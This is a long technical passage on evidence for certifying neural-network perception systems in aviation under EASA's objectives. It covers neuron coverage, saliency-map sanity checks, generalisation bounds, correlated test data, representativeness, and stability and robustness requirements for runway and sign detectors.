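| Top-k coverage | Units that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test / number of units |

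Boundary coverage is a strange target for a certification project. If the training data represent the ODD well, a test set from the same domain should rarely push a unit's activation outside the range seen in training. High coverage would suggest that the training data are incomplete or that the tests are unrealistic.

A stricter family imitates modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires only at Level A. If a program warns when fuel is low and the engine is running, testers must show that each of these conditions can change the outcome by itself. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, treat a unit in one layer as a condition and a unit in the next layer as the decision. Their sign-sign criterion requires two inputs, x and x′, such that

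- the condition unit is active for one input and inactive for the other
- every other unit in its layer stays active or stays inactive
- the decision unit switches between active and inactive.

The other three criteria replace one or both of the switches with a sufficiently large change in value.

Ordinary images will rarely form such pairs. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of handwritten digits in a network with 268 units. Two images of the same digit each activated about 84 units and had 74 of these in common, so about 20 units differed. To change just one unit in a layer, testers generally have to construct artificial inputs. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), the number of comparisons also grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of units. Pei and colleagues report 94,059 units for the image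 classifier ResNet50, so testing it with 50,000 images would require about 2 × 10¹⁹ comparisons.

The number of units in an image network depends on a counting convention, because the network applies each filter across the whole picture. Pei and colleagues count 14,888 units in the classifier VGG-16, which is correct only if each filter counts once. The first layer alone computes 3.2 million values per image. With this convention, a filter that has responded to a sign in the left half of the picture also counts as covered for the right half.

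### Evidence for and against neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks for tasks such as recognising digits, steering cars and detecting malicious files. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed 100% of each network's code but activated only 0.3% to 33.1% of its neurons. Neuron coverage is therefore harder to satisfy than statement coverage, though this does not show that it finds more faults.

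Pei and colleagues' better evidence comes from generating tests. DeepXplore changes an image step by step until several networks trained for the same task disagree about it, and it can also reward activating units that earlier tests had not activated. One driving network correctly steered left on an image but steered right, into a guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. In three experiments with 2,000 starting images each, the reward for coverage made the generated images 7% to 30% more varied, measured by how much their pixels differed from the starting image. With the reward, DeepXplore also found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues argue that variety matters more, because many disagreements can have the same cause.

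The threshold is a weak point. For networks whose layers have different output ranges, Pei and colleagues rescale each layer's outputs so that the least active unit is at 0 and the most active at 1, and count a unit as covered if its rescaled output is above 0.75. The most active unit in a layer therefore always counts, however small its original output. A unit at 0.74 doesn't count, although it influences the result almost as much as one at 0.76.

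*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offered another explanation for the early successes. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial inputs, which are altered to cause errors, were spread throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images were very sparse there. Tools that aimed for coverage probably found faults mainly because they searched for adversarial inputs, with little contribution from the coverage itself.

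Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, tested the effect of coverage more directly. They added a term to existing attack algorithms that rewards activating more varied units. Higher coverage led to test sets that revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and were less balanced among the predicted classes. This is strong evidence against generating tests to maximise coverage, but it does not rule out measuring the coverage of realistic images collected for other reasons.

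The evidence for such images is also discouraging. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites several studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in natural test sets, although a correlation did appear when the sets included adversarial inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison with a larger model and sharper images, and confirmed that coverage-guided methods are less effective than methods that follow the gradient of the loss.

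Neural Coverage (NLC), a newer criterion published in 2023, measures how the outputs of a whole layer vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) found that NLC is not monotonic, so adding a test can lower the score, and that the score can depend on the order of the tests. Any measure of spread can fall when a test is added. If a unit's outputs for two tests are 0 and 10, their variance is 25, and a third test with an output of 5 reduces it to 16.7. An applicant could then raise the score by deleting tests, which no authority should accept.

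*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a more basic objection to all these criteria. It argues that high coverage implies that the tests exercise many of the features learned in training, which may only mean that the test set has the same biases as the training set. If the network never learned to recognise a snow-covered sign, it has no unit for one, and no coverage figure will show that the tests need snow. Structural coverage of ordinary code can't reveal a missing function either, but checking the code against its requirements can.

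A coverage measurement may still help testers notice what their tests lack. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) considers only the units that contribute most to the output, groups each unit's values into clusters, and counts the combinations of clusters that the tests reach. If one of these units responded to grass, the missing combinations could prompt the testers to collect images of signs on concrete.

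If a unit's sum is negative for every training and test image, its output is zero each time, and deleting it doesn't change the network's answers to those images. But an unusual input might activate it in service, with an effect nobody has observed. Removing it is like removing the forgotten debugging code, except that the engineers don't know whether the unit would have helped or done harm.

### EASA's explainability objectives

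EASA's concept paper does not require neuron coverage. It has separate objectives on development explainability, the insight that engineers, authorities and accident investigators need into how a model produces its results. EXP-01 requires the applicant to list these people, EXP-02 to determine what each group needs explained, and EXP-03 to identify and document methods that meet those needs. Other objectives cover explanations for pilots.

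According to EASA, explanations of a network should at least help strengthen the link between input and output, detect bias that remains in the model, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviours. Methods for explaining the whole model include showing its filters and the inputs that most activate a unit. A single output can be explained with a map of the pixels that influenced it or a simple model that approximates the network near that input. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and expects it to change with research.

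For the sign detector, an applicant might submit the following:

| EASA's goal | Possible evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Link between input and output | Tests that cover the sign, its characters and its background in turn | Applies only to the images tested |
| Remaining bias | Maps for correct and wrong detections, sorted by airport and weather | A reviewer must recognise the bias in the map |
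| No unintended behaviour | An account of the most influential units, with the effect of removing each | Says nothing about the units left out |

According to EASA, if a function approved for one airport moves to another, the need under EXP-02 stays the same, but EXP-03 applies again. A map that showed no dependence on the background at Boston is poor evidence for San Diego.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, reject this line of work for certification. They argue that there are too many network designs to certify each by its internals. They also argue that understanding the inner layers may help with debugging but is unnecessary when the evaluation covers the whole system's performance. They would test the network as a black box, much as engineers qualify hardware.

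Black-box testing is a reasonable way to estimate how often a network fails in known conditions. It works less well for innocuity, because it reveals unrequested behaviour only in the conditions sampled. An engineer can trace the impact of a single parameter on the output by changing one weight, running the image again and measuring the difference exactly, so Durand and colleagues go too far when they call this impossible. However, the engineer has no requirement against which to judge whether the difference is right.

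### Attribution maps and sanity checks

An attribution map, also known as a saliency map, colours each pixel of an image by its contribution to the network's output. The simplest version uses the derivative of the score S, for example the score for "holding-position sign", with respect to each pixel:

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A large value means that a slight change in the pixel would change the score a lot. But the derivative can be zero even when the score depends on the feature. Suppose that S = 1 − r(1 − x), where x is the redness of a patch. At x = 2 the score is 1 and the derivative is 0, because a little more or less red makes no difference, but without any red the score would be 0.

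Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this with integrated gradients. They choose a baseline image x′, often entirely black, and add up the derivatives along the straight path from it to the real image:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da

The values add up to the difference in score between the two images, so the redness in the example receives the full 1. But the values also depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the black background of an American taxiway location sign, which has yellow characters, would get no credit even if the network relied on it.

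Other methods change the calculation inside the network. Grad-CAM weights the outputs of the filters in a late layer by their average effect on the score, then combines them into a coarse map. Guided backpropagation follows the derivatives backwards but discards negative values, which gives much sharper pictures.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that sharp saliency maps can be misleading. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. The classifiers soon recognised nothing, so a map that explained their decisions should have changed completely. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which leave nothing meaningful to learn. Plain derivatives and Grad-CAM passed these checks. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps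 stayed much the same after the upper layers had become random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. A reviewer who saw the outline of a sign in such a map might wrongly conclude that the network was using the sign.

The randomisation check also has limits. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that the lower layers keep their trained weights at first. A filter that responds strongly will therefore probably still influence the output, so some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is correct. An uninformative map can also do well on the check just by changing a lot.

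A more relevant check for EXP-02 is whether maps help people find a cue they don't already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to depend on artificial cues planted in the images. The explanations were ineffective when users did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue had no location to highlight, such as a blurred background. Some maps also suggested that a network depended on a cue it did not use. An applicant could run the same kind of trial by planting a cue in a copy of the sign data and asking reviewers who don't know about it to find it. Without such a trial, plausible maps are weak evidence that the detector has no residual bias.

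### Whether a unit can be traced to a requirement

Tracing the network itself would mean linking units, or combinations of units, to the requirements. The idea is older than the current objectives. Pei and colleagues justified neuron coverage by observing that each unit tends to respond to a specific feature, though they conceded that this is not always true. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found a clear exception in an image classifier, a unit that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. A picture of a cat would "cover" this unit without testing its response to cars.

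Such cases supported the view that networks routinely mix unrelated concepts in one unit because they have more concepts to represent than units. Two recent publications dispute how common this is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that individual units are mostly understandable and estimates that roughly 90% of the units in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic found that a unit rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

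Both results concern language models, and a camera network might differ. Even if 90% of VGG-16's 14,888 units had a main function, about 1,500 would lack one. A unit with a main function can also have minor ones, and a sign detector's use of grass could be one of these. A trace to a requirement has to hold for every input, but Anthropic's finding does not rule out a unit that contributes one concept to some inputs and an unrelated concept to others.

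*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured what units in vision networks respond to by comparing the region of each image where a unit was most active with regions that people had labelled as, for example, "car" or "grass". A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the two regions overlapped by more than 4% of their combined area. Because this threshold is so low, a unit labelled "car" may also respond to many other things.

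A unit can respond to something in an image without affecting the network's answer, because later layers may not use the unit's output. To find out whether a unit has an effect, engineers have to switch it off and observe the answer. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this with a scene classifier in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measuring how well it told ski resorts from other scenes. Removing the four most important of the 512 units in one layer reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Those four units responded to things such as snow and mountain tops. Removing the top 20 reduced accuracy to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

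A safety argument also needs to show that nothing outside the explanation affects the output. The same study came close to testing this by keeping only those 20 units in the layer and removing the other 492. Accuracy on ski resorts was then 77.7%, so the 20 units account for most of the performance. But the remaining 3.7 points came from the other units, and the figures are averages over one set of images. A unit that makes no difference on any of those images could still determine the output for an image outside the set.

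NASA's Prophecy tool is a step towards statements that hold more generally. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat describes how the tool infers likely rules of the form "if this condition holds, the network gives this output" and then tries to prove them. Even when a rule about which units are active has been proved, someone still has to work out what that pattern means on a taxiway.

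The trace also lacks a requirement at its other end. No engineer specified that the sign detector shall contain a unit for red surfaces, so someone would have to write that requirement after finding the unit. EASA allows something similar when a component moves from Level D to Level C, where reverse engineering may supply missing development records. But a requirement copied from a unit's behaviour will always match it, so comparing the two proves nothing. The comparison becomes useful when safety engineers who did not train the network judge whether the behaviour is wanted. They might accept a unit for red surfaces and reject one for grass. They would have to repeat this review after each retraining, because the same behaviour may then be spread over different units.

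## Evidence about performance on unseen data

Nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, so the argument for its performance rests mainly on tests. Suppose a sign detector misses 20 of 1,000 test images. Its error rate on those images is 2%, but it will process other images on the aircraft, and another 1,000 from the same source might have produced 14 misses or 27. If the test images are independent of one another and resemble those in operation, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 2.9%. Both conditions are hard to meet with a camera on an aircraft.

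### The generalisation gap in LM-04 and LM-14

Under objective LM-04, EASA asks the applicant for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The bounds apply to the generalisation gap G, the difference between the model's error on the development data and its expected error in operation. The data are a random sample, so no useful bound can be certain. The applicant therefore states it with a tolerance ε and a probability δ:

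P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the generalization gap is below one percentage point for at least 95 of every 100 datasets that the developer might have drawn. For the remaining datasets, at most 5%, the gap can be larger, and the developer's performance estimate is then wrong for the whole fleet, not just for 5% of flights.

LM-04 is part of the preparation for training. Once the model exists, LM-14 requires the applicant to check the anticipated bound on the test data. Suppose the applicant anticipated a gap below 3 points, and the network has an error of 1% on the training data and 2.5% on the test data. If the test set is large enough to estimate the true error to within 1 point, that error is at most 3.5%, so the gap is at most 2.5 points and the bound holds. With only 1,000 test images, the uncertainty is nearly 4 points, and the applicant could not tell from the same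 scores whether the bound holds.

### Bounds from the complexity of the network

As an example of a bound that needs no test data, EASA prints one based on the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis:

G < √( [d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)] / n )

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the model family can reproduce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, because they can separate three points under any labelling if the points are not in a row, but cannot do this for any set of four. A model family that can fit any labels can also fit wrong ones, so a low training error is little evidence of performance on unseen data until n is much larger than d.

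If the VC dimension and the number of training examples are both one million, the fraction is almost exactly log 2, or 0.69, and the bound on the gap is 0.83. A network with no training errors could still be wrong on up to 83% of new inputs. Vapnik's usual version adds 1 to the first logarithm, which makes the bound 1.30, larger than any possible gap. The developer would need about 120 billion examples to bring the bound in the printed version down to 0.01.

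A VC dimension of one million is low for a network that processes images. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a two-year project for EASA, puts a network's VC dimension at roughly the number of weights times the number of layers. Training sets in aviation are also much smaller. Durand and colleagues trained their runway detector on 28,442 images. With that many images and a VC dimension of one million, the formula would require the square root of a negative number.

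### Bounds from an independent test set

A separate test set gives a much better bound. For one network and n independent test examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives

ε = √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 examples are enough for a tolerance of 0.01 at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. Reducing δ, the probability that the bound fails, to 1 in 10 million raises the number to only 81,000, but making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies the number by 100. If the network makes very few errors, other formulas give tighter bounds. For example, 15,000 tests without any error would show, at 95% confidence, an error rate below 0.02%.

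A bound from the test set needs fewer examples because the set has to be representative for only one network. Training searches a huge number of possible networks for one that does well on the training data, and some will do well by luck. A bound from training data has to rule this out for every candidate. If there are K candidates, the developer has to divide δ by K, and the required number of examples becomes log(K/δ) / (2ε²).

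| What the bound has to cover | Candidates K | Examples for ε = 0.01 at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One network, fixed before the test | 1 | 15,000 |
| Ten attempts, where developers learn only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass | 10 | 26,500 |
| Ten attempts, where developers see every score | About 10⁵² | 610,000 |
| Every setting of a million 32-bit weights | 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 111 billion |

The last row comes close to the VC result by plain counting. The middle rows show what happens when developers reuse a test set. If they learn only that an attempt failed, there is one possible second attempt. If they see the score, they can design a different second network for every possible score, and the number of candidates multiplies with each round. If they see which images the network got wrong, they can train on those images, and the test set becomes training data. These are worst cases. Ten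 looks at a score usually weaken the evidence less, but an authority cannot tell from the final score how much they weakened it.

Durand and colleagues propose that an internal certification team, possibly with representatives of the authority, hold back part of every data collection and run each candidate model itself. The developers would receive the results and a general description of the failures, but never the images. A description such as "it fails in low sun" still reveals something about the test set, so the team should limit the number of test rounds or replace the set after a few.

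EASA allows bounds for LM-04 to come from the testing phase because those based on complexity are often too large for neural networks. But if a bound comes from the test set, checking it on the same set under LM-14 provides no further evidence. The applicant would need a second test set or a maximum gap committed to beforehand, as in the example above.

### Attempts at tighter bounds

The two kinds of bound can complement each other. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports on a joint project of the FAA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft. It recommends a large test set for the performance figure, and bounds based on complexity as a warning that a network may be too large for its data. Bounds based on complexity were loose at the time. In the report's example,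 the best one guaranteed an accuracy of only a little over 5% for a classifier that achieved 65% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

That bound relied on compression. If developers can compress a network into fewer bits without changing its behaviour much, there are fewer candidates to count. Compressing the million weights in the table from 32 million bits to 100,000 would lower the number of examples required from 111 billion to about 350 million.

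Three years later, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues described trials of several bounds on aviation tasks in *MLEAP*, the summary of the project's final report. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. This fits the formula. A network with 10,000 weights in five layers has a VC dimension of very roughly 50,000. A billion simulated encounters between aircraft would bring the printed bound down to 0.023, but nobody can collect a billion labelled photographs of runways.

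The MLEAP Consortium also warns against using complexity measures to choose between networks. It cites a study of more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 trained image networks, in which some measures failed badly. For certain measures based on the size of the weights, networks with better values generalised worse.

Research on language models has since produced tighter bounds. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) derives bounds that shrink as models and their training data grow together. These bounds cover the average loss in predicting text for models trained on very large datasets, and they do not carry over to the share of runways that a camera system misses. For a perception task at Level C, an untouched test set is still the more practical source of a bound.

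### Bias, variance and reproducibility

A bound limits the gap but does not show where errors come from. Objective LM-07-SL addresses the sources of error through bias and variance. Suppose an image shows a runway 500 metres away, and a developer trains five networks from each of two model families, each on a different sample of the data.

| Family | Five estimates (m) | Bias (m) | Variance (m²) | Mean squared error (m²) |
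|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 506, 508, 510, 512, 514 | 10 | 8 | 108 |
| Complex | 480, 490, 495, 515, 520 | 0 | 230 | 230 |

The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, plus label noise if the labels are imperfect. The complex family is right on average, but the aircraft carries one network, not the average of five. The simple family is the better choice here, and it is also more reproducible because a different sample would have led to nearly the same network. EASA accepts a simpler family with more bias as long as it meets the performance requirements, since simpler models are usually easier to train and explain and may generalise better.

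EASA gives bootstrapping and the jackknife as examples of ways to choose the data for these repeated trainings. In bootstrapping, the developer draws several new training sets at random from the original, allowing repeats, and trains a network on each. The jackknife leaves out one example at a time, which would require 28,442 trainings for 28,442 images, so it suits only small models.

The textbook advice behind LM-07-SL is to choose a model family complex enough for low bias but not so complex that variance becomes high. This advice is unreliable for large networks. The MLEAP Consortium describes "double descent", in which the error on new data falls as models grow, rises until the number of weights roughly matches the number of training examples, and then falls again. A developer therefore can't infer high variance from a network's size and has to measure it.

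LM-08 then requires the selected model to meet the bias and variance limits set under LM-02, measured only on the training data. More usefully, the guidance recommends that applicants examine the training errors for systematic patterns and correct them. If most of the large errors come from one runway, more images of it will probably help. This analysis can't reveal errors on a runway that is missing from the training data.

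### Failure-free hours

The safety assessment uses failures per flight hour rather than errors per image. The most direct way to measure this rate is to operate the system and count failures. If failures occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). The limit for a major failure is 1 in 100,000 hours, and at that rate the chance drops to 5% after about 300,000 hours. A trial would therefore have to run that long without a failure. One failure during the trial raises the requirement to 474,000 hours, and two raise it to 630,000.

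A system that only just meets the target has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 hours, and so of failing such a trial. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the target.

Software engineers studied this problem long before neural networks reached aviation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that life-critical software would need impractically long testing. The target for catastrophic failures is 1 in a billion hours, for which the same calculation gives 3 billion hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failure can give it only about an even chance of surviving another t hours. Any stronger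 claim needs other evidence, such as how engineers developed the program.

Level C is an intermediate case, where collecting flight hours as evidence is expensive but possible. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would collect 300,000 hours in a year, and the network could run on board without influencing the flight. The hours would count only for that version of the network, and only if someone recognised every failure. A manufacturer that retrained the network after eleven months would have to start again unless it could show that the old evidence still applied.

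Durand and colleagues use simulation to try to avoid the long wait. They assign their runway detector Level C and allow one failure in 10,000 approaches. Showing this directly would take 30,000 approaches without a failure. Their method selects simulated positions near the boundary between success and failure, fits a statistical model of where the detector fails, and weights the result by how likely each position is. In an example that they deliberately stopped after 33 iterations, the estimate was 5.8 failures in 1,000 approaches, 58 times the allowed rate. They suggest using the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, or improving it where it fails.

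The method needs few tests, but each sample is one position, so 5.8 in 1,000 is a share of positions, while the target applies to approaches. Under the assumed distribution of distances, a detector that failed at every position beyond 3.7 miles would score about 6 in 1,000, yet it would fail at the start of every approach flown from 4 miles. The figure can't be compared with the target until someone defines how many failed positions make a failed approach.

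### Frames, approaches and runways

The same difficulty arises with video. At ten frames a second, a network with 99.9% accuracy makes 36 errors an hour. These could be isolated errors that a filter removes or a single 3.6-second outage just before touchdown, and the accuracy would be the same in both cases.

The FAA and Daedalean measured how long errors stay correlated in a system that finds the runway in a camera image and calculates the aircraft's position relative to it. In the version that only advises the pilot, wrong guidance without a warning counts as a major failure, so the guidance function needs Level C. At six frames a second, the errors of the network that locates the runway's edges stayed correlated for about 3 seconds on average, so 18 consecutive frames give about as much evidence about the average error as one independent frame. A million frames, or 46 hours of video, give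 about as much as 55,000 independent frames.

Correlation between frames affects other results in the project. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a probability of 1.6 in 10 million that the system would lose track of a runway during a five-minute approach, if the detector misses 10% of frames and the tracker loses the runway after ten misses in a row. They assume that misses in successive frames are independent, and say that a complete assessment would have to include correlation. If the same 10% of misses came in runs of 3 seconds, the 1,800 frames would contain ten runs of 18 misses, and the tracker would lose the runway about ten times per approach.

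Even the 3 seconds are probably too optimistic. The formula for correlation first subtracts the average error of each approach, so an error that lasts for the whole approach does not affect the result. Balduzzi and colleagues found such errors on one runway, which they left out when they illustrated how to obtain a bound from test data. The network's errors there were clearly biased, most likely for lack of training data. For the example, they also used validation data and assumed that a test set of a million images had given the same values. They disclose all this, and the calculation still works as a demonstration, but the excluded runway may be the most informative evidence because it shows that the network can be wrong throughout an approach.

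If errors on the same flight resemble one another, the number of images overstates the evidence. For flights with m images each and a correlation ρ between errors on the same flight, the effective number of independent images is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Durand and colleagues have 3,488 test images from nine flights, about 388 per flight. If all the images were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a tolerance of 2.1 percentage points. If images from the same flight have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size falls to 88 and the tolerance rises to about 13 points. If all images from a flight succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is nine and the tolerance is 41 points. In both correlated cases, nine more flights would reduce the tolerance much more than extra frames from the same nine, which would hardly help.

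Correlation also matters when developers split the data. Two successive frames are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the network is tested on an image it has practically seen. Durand and colleagues therefore keep all images from one landing in the same set. They still let the network train on the runways it will be tested on, and intend to cover every airport where the aircraft will operate. This is reasonable if the operational design domain (ODD) lists those airports, but the score then measures performance on new approaches to known runways and provides little evidence of performance on a new runway.

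### Whether the test data resemble operation

All these calculations assume that the test data are a random draw from the conditions the aircraft will meet. Balduzzi and colleagues checked part of this for their training and validation data. They divided each of three position parameters into ten intervals and found data in about 700 of the resulting 1,000 cells. Many of the empty cells represent positions that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach far to one side. The project also had too few images in bad weather and none of runways wider than 50 metres, and it still needed desert backgrounds. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the data were "not complete enough".

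Even data that fill every cell are representative only if the proportions are also right. If a network misses 1% of signs in clear air and 20% in fog, it misses 2.9% on a test set with 10% fog and 10.5% at an airport that has fog half the time. A developer who knows the local weather can correct for this by weighting the two error rates. For most other conditions nobody has such statistics, and the MLEAP Consortium lists the lack of reliable information about real operating conditions as one of the main difficulties.

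The project looked for better methods. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative, and tried academic methods and commercial tools on tables, images and speech. None could isolate the effect of even some of these factors, and the results on speech were not helpful. Galibert and colleagues nevertheless found the methods useful for organising an expert's review. The MLEAP Consortium advises combining several methods, before and after training, and requiring designers to document how they dealt with each factor. An authority can examine this documentation, but the approach does not produce a number that can be used in a bound.

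Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing generalisation bounds with other techniques, including conformal prediction, which attaches a margin to each output. The developer runs the network on, say, 999 fresh examples, sorts the errors by size and takes the 950th smallest. If that error is 12 metres, a range of 12 metres either side of the estimate will contain the true distance for at least 95% of new inputs on average. The method works for any network, but it also requires the new inputs to come from the same source as the 999 examples.

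A simple calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Let q be the share of operation that the test data do not represent at all, and e the error rate on the rest. Then the total error rate can be as high as

(1 − q) · e + q

If e is 0.02% and q is 0.1%, meaning that one flight hour in 1,000 takes place in conditions that nobody thought to test, the total can reach 0.12%, most of it from q. More test data of the same kind reduce only the uncertainty about e.

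Simulation can supply the missing conditions if someone has thought of them, and it is the only safe way to fill some of the FAA and Daedalean project's empty cells. But testing on a million simulated images gives a precise error rate only for the simulator. To estimate the aircraft's error rate, the developer has to add the difference between simulated and real performance, which can be measured only with real flights. Durand and colleagues therefore want flight tests to validate the simulator, and use only real images in their certification set.

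A developer could fly 200 approaches, recreate each one in the simulator and compare the results. Even if the network succeeded or failed on the same approaches in both, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That is 150 times the failure rate Durand and colleagues allow for their detector, so even perfect agreement would not let the developer use simulation to show that the detector meets its target. The comparison would still be useful because a single disagreement would show the developer where the simulator is wrong.

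## Stability and robustness to changes in the input

An error rate is an average over many images, so it does not limit how much a network's outputs can differ between two images that look the same to a pilot. Suppose a camera photographs a runway twice within a hundredth of a second. The view barely changes, but electronic noise slightly alters most of the pixels. The network could still place the aircraft 1,000 metres from the runway in the first image and 1,400 metres in the second. Gariel and colleagues attribute such jumps to the same nonlinearity that makes networks flexible enough for the task.

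### Setting the limits

A network f is stable if, for every input x in the operational design domain (ODD) and every altered input x′,

‖x − x′‖ < δ implies ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ < ε

The double bars stand for the size of a change. For an image, this can be the largest change in any single pixel. A requirement must specify values for δ, which depends on the sensor, and ε, which depends on the aircraft.

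To find δ, engineers can photograph an unchanging scene several hundred times and calculate how much each pixel varies. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 brightness levels. In an image of a million pixels, the largest error in any pixel is typically about three levels, and a δ of three would be too small for more than 40% of images. Noise exceeds four levels in only about one image in 40,000, but at ten frames a second that is still about once an hour.

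To find ε, engineers work back from the error the aircraft can tolerate. Suppose the guidance can accept an error of 5% in the distance to the runway, and the network's ordinary error already uses up 3%. Noise may then add 2%. The runway is 45 metres wide, and the camera shows a one-metre object 1,000 metres away as two pixels. The system calculates the distance from the runway's width in the image:

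distance in metres = 90,000 / width in pixels

A 2% change in distance therefore corresponds to about a 2% change in width. Noise could move the runway's left and right corners in opposite directions, so each corner can be allowed to move by only half that change in width.

| Distance | Width in the image | Allowed change in width | ε for each corner | Effect of a one-pixel change in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
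| 1,000 m | 90 pixels | 1.8 pixels | 0.9 pixels | 11 m |
| 3,000 m | 30 pixels | 0.6 pixels | 0.3 pixels | 100 m |
| 6,000 m | 15 pixels | 0.3 pixels | 0.15 pixels | 400 m |

A uniform limit of two pixels, like the one in the earlier sign detector example, would be too loose at all three distances. At 3,000 metres, it would allow noise alone to change the estimated distance by about 13%.

A stable network can still be wrong. One that always answered "1,000 metres" would be perfectly stable. Robustness instead concerns performance, which must stay acceptable when conditions are bad:

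P(f, c) ≥ p for every adverse condition c in a stated list

Here P could be the share of images in which the distance is correct to within 5%, and p could be the lowest share acceptable for the system in, say, heavy snow.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L combines δ and ε in one number. It is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. If engineers know L, they know that noise smaller than δ moves the output by less than L · δ.

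An upper limit on L is easy to calculate by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can enlarge a change. However, this limit is often far too high. Suppose the first layer has two identical units, each of which doubles a positive input, and the second layer multiplies one unit's output by 2 and the other's by −2 and adds the results. The first layer can double a change and the second can multiply it by 4, so the calculated limit is 8. But the two results always cancel out, so the output never changes and L is actually 0.

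Even the exact constant can be too loose to help, because the steepest place in the ODD determines it everywhere. In the runway example, the constant for converting width to distance is 400 metres per pixel if the ODD extends to 6,000 metres. At 1,000 metres, this constant would allow a 1.8-pixel change in width to shift the distance by 720 metres, but the real shift is 20 metres. Separate constants for small parts of the ODD are much more useful.

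A network that chooses between "climb" and "descend" has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its answer jumps at the boundary between the two. Engineers then have to exclude a stated zone around the boundary from the requirement, or apply the requirement to the scores that determine the answer.

### What LM-12 and LM-13 cover

Under objective LM-12, EASA expects the applicant to verify that the trained model is stable over the whole ODD under the fluctuations expected in operation, such as sensor noise. The tests should cover ordinary situations, edge cases (rare in one ODD parameter), corner cases (rare in at least two) and singular points, where a calculation breaks down or its result jumps. For example, a landing aid might follow whichever runway the network detects with the most confidence. If the network detects two parallel runways with confidences of 51% and 49%, a little noise can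 reverse their order and shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

Objective LM-13 concerns robustness in adverse conditions. It again includes singular points, edge cases and corner cases, such as snow and fog. It adds out-of-distribution tests, which use inputs unlike the development data, and "adversarial" tests, which are not based on any requirement but may affect the expected behaviour.

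Edge and corner cases come under both objectives because the tester asks a different question each time:

| Change | Objective | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Camera noise in clear weather | LM-12 | The output stays within ε |
| The same noise in an image of heavy snow | LM-12, as an edge case | The output stays within ε |
| The heavy snow itself | LM-13, as an edge case | Performance meets the level set for snow |
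| Wildfire smoke that the ODD excludes | LM-13, out-of-distribution | Wrong outputs do no unacceptable harm |
| A disturbance that a search program found | LM-13, adversarial | The error stays within the safety limit |

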